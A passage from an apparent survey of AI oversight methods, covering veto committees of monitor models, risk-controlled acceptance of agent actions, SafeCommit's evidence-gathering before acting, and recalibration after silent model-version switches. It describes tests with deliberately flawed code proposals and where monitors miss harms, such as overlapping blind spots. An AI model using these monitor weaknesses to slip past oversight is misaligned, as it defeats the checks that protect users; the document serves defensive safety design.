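The long-run rate of harm therefore stays at or below the target even if conditions change or someone picks the situations to cause trouble. The proof requires a harmless baseline and overseers whose scores distinguish every other action from it. In a test on 300 programming tasks, some of the proposed solutions contained deliberate flaws, and ten weaker models acted as overseers. With a target of 5%, the system solved 14% of tasks and accepted a flawed solution on 5.0%. Always choosing the simplest solution solved 12% and accepted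 no flawed solutions, while ignoring the overseers solved 29% but accepted flawed solutions on 55%.

This method learns from harm that has already happened, so it suits frequent errors that people can notice and repair. Overman and Bayati say it is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

### Gathering evidence before acting

Most of these methods refer or drop an action when its safety is in doubt. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) lets the agent investigate instead. It is for agents that rely on stored memories, which may be out of date or forged. It treats each plausible explanation of the evidence as a "world", and each world has a veto.

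Suppose an agent remembers that a folder contains only temporary files. In one world this is still true, and in another the folder now holds shared results. Deleting the folder is safe only in the first world, so the second blocks it. Checking who owns the folder may show which world the agent is in, whereas asking the user "Are you sure?" may not.

The system works as follows.

1. It lists possible worlds and removes those that contradict firm evidence.
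2. It scores each remaining world by how badly it fits the evidence, and keeps those below a cutoff. The designer sets the cutoff on past cases where the true world is known, so that the system keeps the true world at least 95% of the time.
3. If some action is safe in every world it has kept, the agent may carry it out.
4. If there is no such action, the system chooses a harmless check that is likely to remove the worlds blocking an action, taking the cost of the check into account. It then starts again.
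5. If no check is worth making or the allowance for checks runs out, the agent waits, asks a human or gives up.

An action that passes step 3 can be unsafe only if the system has dropped the true world. The probability of an unsafe action is therefore at most α, here 5%, if the coverage in step 2 still holds when the agent acts. If the list in step 1 leaves out the true world with probability β, the limit becomes α + β.

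Akewar and Ranjan tested the system in a simulation with three to six worlds and three possible actions per case. Each of the ten runs used 2,000 cases to set the cutoff and 4,000 to test it.

| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | No action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the most plausible world | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Make one random check, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% |
| SafeCommit without checks | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% |
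| SafeCommit with up to two checks | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% |

Making any check at all accounted for most of the improvement over acting immediately. Choosing checks by the vetoes they might remove then roughly halved the remaining unsafe actions. The system needed only 0.55 checks per case on average.

When the researchers left the true world off the list in about 10% of cases, the rate of unsafe actions rose to 10.1%, within the limit of 15.1%. Further checks can't correct the omission, because they only distinguish between worlds on the list.

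In the simulation, checks always gave correct answers, and the system always knew which actions were safe in which world. Real agents would have to use messy evidence to work out which world they are in and which actions are safe there. Checks also help only when a veto comes from uncertainty about facts, so checking a folder won't satisfy a colleague who understands the proposal and dislikes it.

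### Long jobs and recalibration

A limit on the risk of each action can still allow a large risk over a whole job. Suppose 1% of proposals are harmful, and the designer wants at most a 5% chance of any harm in a job of 100 actions. Without a committee, the expected number of harmful actions per job is 1. The committee can miss up to 5% of harmful proposals, because that lowers the expected number to 0.05, and the chance of at least one harmful action can't exceed the expected number, even if the actions are related.

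The designer needs at least 19 labelled harmful actions to guarantee a 5% miss rate with conformal risk control. A job of 1,000 actions requires a 0.5% miss rate, which needs at least 199 labelled harmful actions, and a job of 10,000 actions requires a 0.05% miss rate, which needs at least 1,999. The amount of data needed grows in proportion to the length of the job. Akewar and Ranjan also warn that an agent's later decisions depend on its earlier ones, so cases collected one at a time may not represent a long job.

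The designer should recalibrate whenever the members, their instructions, the agent's tools or the kind of work changes, and whenever the agent is retrained, especially if it has learned from the committee's verdicts. A member that is a language model can change without notice. Yang requested one version of a model for 112 batches of cases, but another version answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50 batches, the only sign of the switch was the version name recorded with each reply.

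In Yang's tests, an older version of one model missed 21 of the 560 harmful actions and wrongly flagged 76 of the 379 acceptable ones. A newer version missed 95 and wrongly flagged 4. A committee calibrated with the older version would have become far more lenient after switching to the newer one. Recording the model version with every verdict and regularly having people label a sample of new actions would reveal such changes.

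### Whether to add another member

To decide whether a new member with a full veto is worth adding, the designer should look only at the actions that the committee would otherwise permit. The new member is worth adding if

harms it alone would catch × cost of a missed harm > acceptable actions it alone would block,

with the cost again measured in lost tasks. The member's own running cost can be added to the right-hand side.

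Its accuracy alone is a poor guide. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives the reduction in missed harm from adding a second member as

*p*₁ × (1 − *q*),

where *p*₁ is the share of harms that the first member misses and *q* is the chance that the second also misses a harm that the first has missed. If the second member makes exactly the same mistakes, *q* is one and the reduction is zero.

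Two of Yang's language models each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions. Adding the second model to the first would have caught 30 of the first model's 59 misses, while adding the pattern-matching rules instead would have caught 52, although the rules alone missed more harmful actions than either model. When Yang extended the rules, their miss rate fell by 20%, but they caught no more of the actions that a panel of three models had missed. The actions did not come from an attacker trying to get around the checks, and the rules missed 53% of harmful actions in a field they weren't written for.

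Adding members eventually does more damage than good, even if they judge independently. Suppose 1% of proposed actions are harmful, and members with full vetoes each object to 5% of acceptable actions and 60% of harmful ones. The first member blocks about eight acceptable actions for every harmful one caught. This ratio is about 2.4 times higher for each member than for the one before, because earlier members leave fewer harmful actions to catch. It reaches about 260 for the fifth member and 47,000 for the eleventh. If missing one harmful action is as bad as blocking 1,000 acceptable ones, the committee should stop at six members.

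The same comparison can show which existing members to remove. *AURA-Eval* (2026) used 243 labelled cases to compare a panel of five language models with each of the ten possible panels of three drawn from it. The full panel was right on 76.5% of the cases where it reached a verdict, and the chosen panel of three on 74.7%. On the cases used to choose it, the best of ten panels will look slightly better than it is, so a designer should check the smaller panel on new cases before removing any members.
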